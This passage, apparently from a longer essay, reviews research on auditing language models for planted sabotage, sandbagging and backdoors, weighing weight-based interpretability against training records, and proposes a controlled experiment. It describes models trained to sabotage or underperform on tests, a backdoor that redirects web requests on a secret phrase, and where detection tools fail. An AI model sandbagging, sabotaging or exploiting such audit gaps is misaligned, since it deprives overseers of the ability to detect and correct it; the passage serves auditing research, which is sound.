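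Human auditors still help. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor two benign models and three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary reports revealed only one saboteur. The human auditor read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The sabotage was overt, however. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI trained some models to underperform on tests and gave others harmless oddities as distractions. The auditors misclassified most of them, and probes raised false alarms over the oddities.

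Success also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), compares models that show the same odd behaviour about equally often but acquired it in different ways. The behaviour was often much harder to detect with tools that read activations when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into a normal stage of training. It was harder still when one model had learned the behaviour from another model's outputs. A developer's ordinary mistakes probably resemble these cases more than they resemble a short, separate course of training on one odd behaviour.

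Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviours that had not been planted in the model. They gave a predictor a conversation containing such a behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one had caused the other. The predictor could read activations but not change them, so the result is not evidence against interventions like the one in the Dallas case.

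### Direct detection or a source of leads?

This evidence could mean that better tools will let auditors find the effects of training directly in the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. The study planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that language models trained to answer questions about activations beat earlier interpretability tools at extracting secrets from other models.

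Records can also be unavailable. *WaXup* (2026) warns that as language models learn to edit weights directly, developers may change a model's behaviour without leaving any training data for an auditor to inspect. If nobody logs the edit, the weights may be the best remaining evidence of the change.

On the other reading, the tools generate leads that training data and records must confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders indicated that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to read the training data, where they found faulty examples whose prompts had been translated but whose responses had not. Karvonen and colleagues add that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

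*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the second reading, though it also shows how much the weights can reveal. Bulut fine-tuned a small model to write code, and in some versions planted a backdoor that sent web requests to a different address when the prompt contained a secret phrase. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and listed the most affected tokens on one page. A language model read this page and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was meant to change.

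It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and only 7 of 320 clean ones, without running either version on any text. When Bulut changed the brief to say that the new address was intended, it flagged one of the 47. The weights, which were the same both times, showed that the model redirected requests but not whether anybody had authorised the change. That information had to come from a written record. The loan assistant has the same problem, because a feature that lowers the chance of approval for people with irregular earnings could be a fault or the lender's approved policy.

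Bulut's method also needs a trusted copy of the original model. It found none of 48 backdoored adapters, while a quick comparison of the two models' outputs found 41. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knew how it worked.

The second reading currently fits the evidence better. Internal tools have found planted behaviours, sometimes without training data, but their success varies with the training method, and in the largest comparison, tests that needed fewer resources did better. An auditor may not need internal tools at all for the lender's small scoring model. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited small medical prediction networks using only queries. It reported patterns that arose by accident in training as faithfully as those the researchers had planted, so someone still had to decide which findings mattered.

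### An experiment that could decide

Existing studies rarely vary one kind of evidence while holding the others fixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) shows how to do this for part of the question by varying how much of a model an automated detector could see, how many test queries it had and how much computation it used. Access mattered most. When the detector saw only the model's final yes-or-no output, it did no better than chance at detecting a planted manipulation, regardless of how many queries or how much computation it had. But the study's data were test queries, so it didn't compare weights with development records.

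A better test of the two readings would randomly assign matched auditors to four groups. All four could query the models, but one group would also get the weights, one the training data and development records, one both, and one neither. The researchers would plant faults using several training methods and ask each auditor to name both the behaviour and its cause. They would also include clean models to measure how often auditors report faults that don't exist. Some of the records should be false or incomplete, because perfect records would give the groups that have them an unrealistic advantage.

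The first reading would gain strong support if auditors with only the weights identified as many behaviours and causes as auditors with both the weights and the records, and made no more false accusations. The second would gain strong support if the auditors with only the weights noticed odd behaviour but named the wrong cause until they saw the records. If auditors with neither did well, that would suggest ordinary testing was enough for these faults.

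The experiment would need many more audits than the four done in 2025. If the true success rates were 40% with weights alone and 70% with both, each group would need about 42 independent audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Automated auditors make this feasible, but the researchers would need many separately trained models, because repeated audits of one model aren't independent.

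The researchers should also include faults that leave no trace in the weights, such as a failed test that someone deleted from the log. An auditor with only the weights should answer "cannot tell" about these faults. Any confident answer would be a guess, and the experiment would show how often auditors give one.
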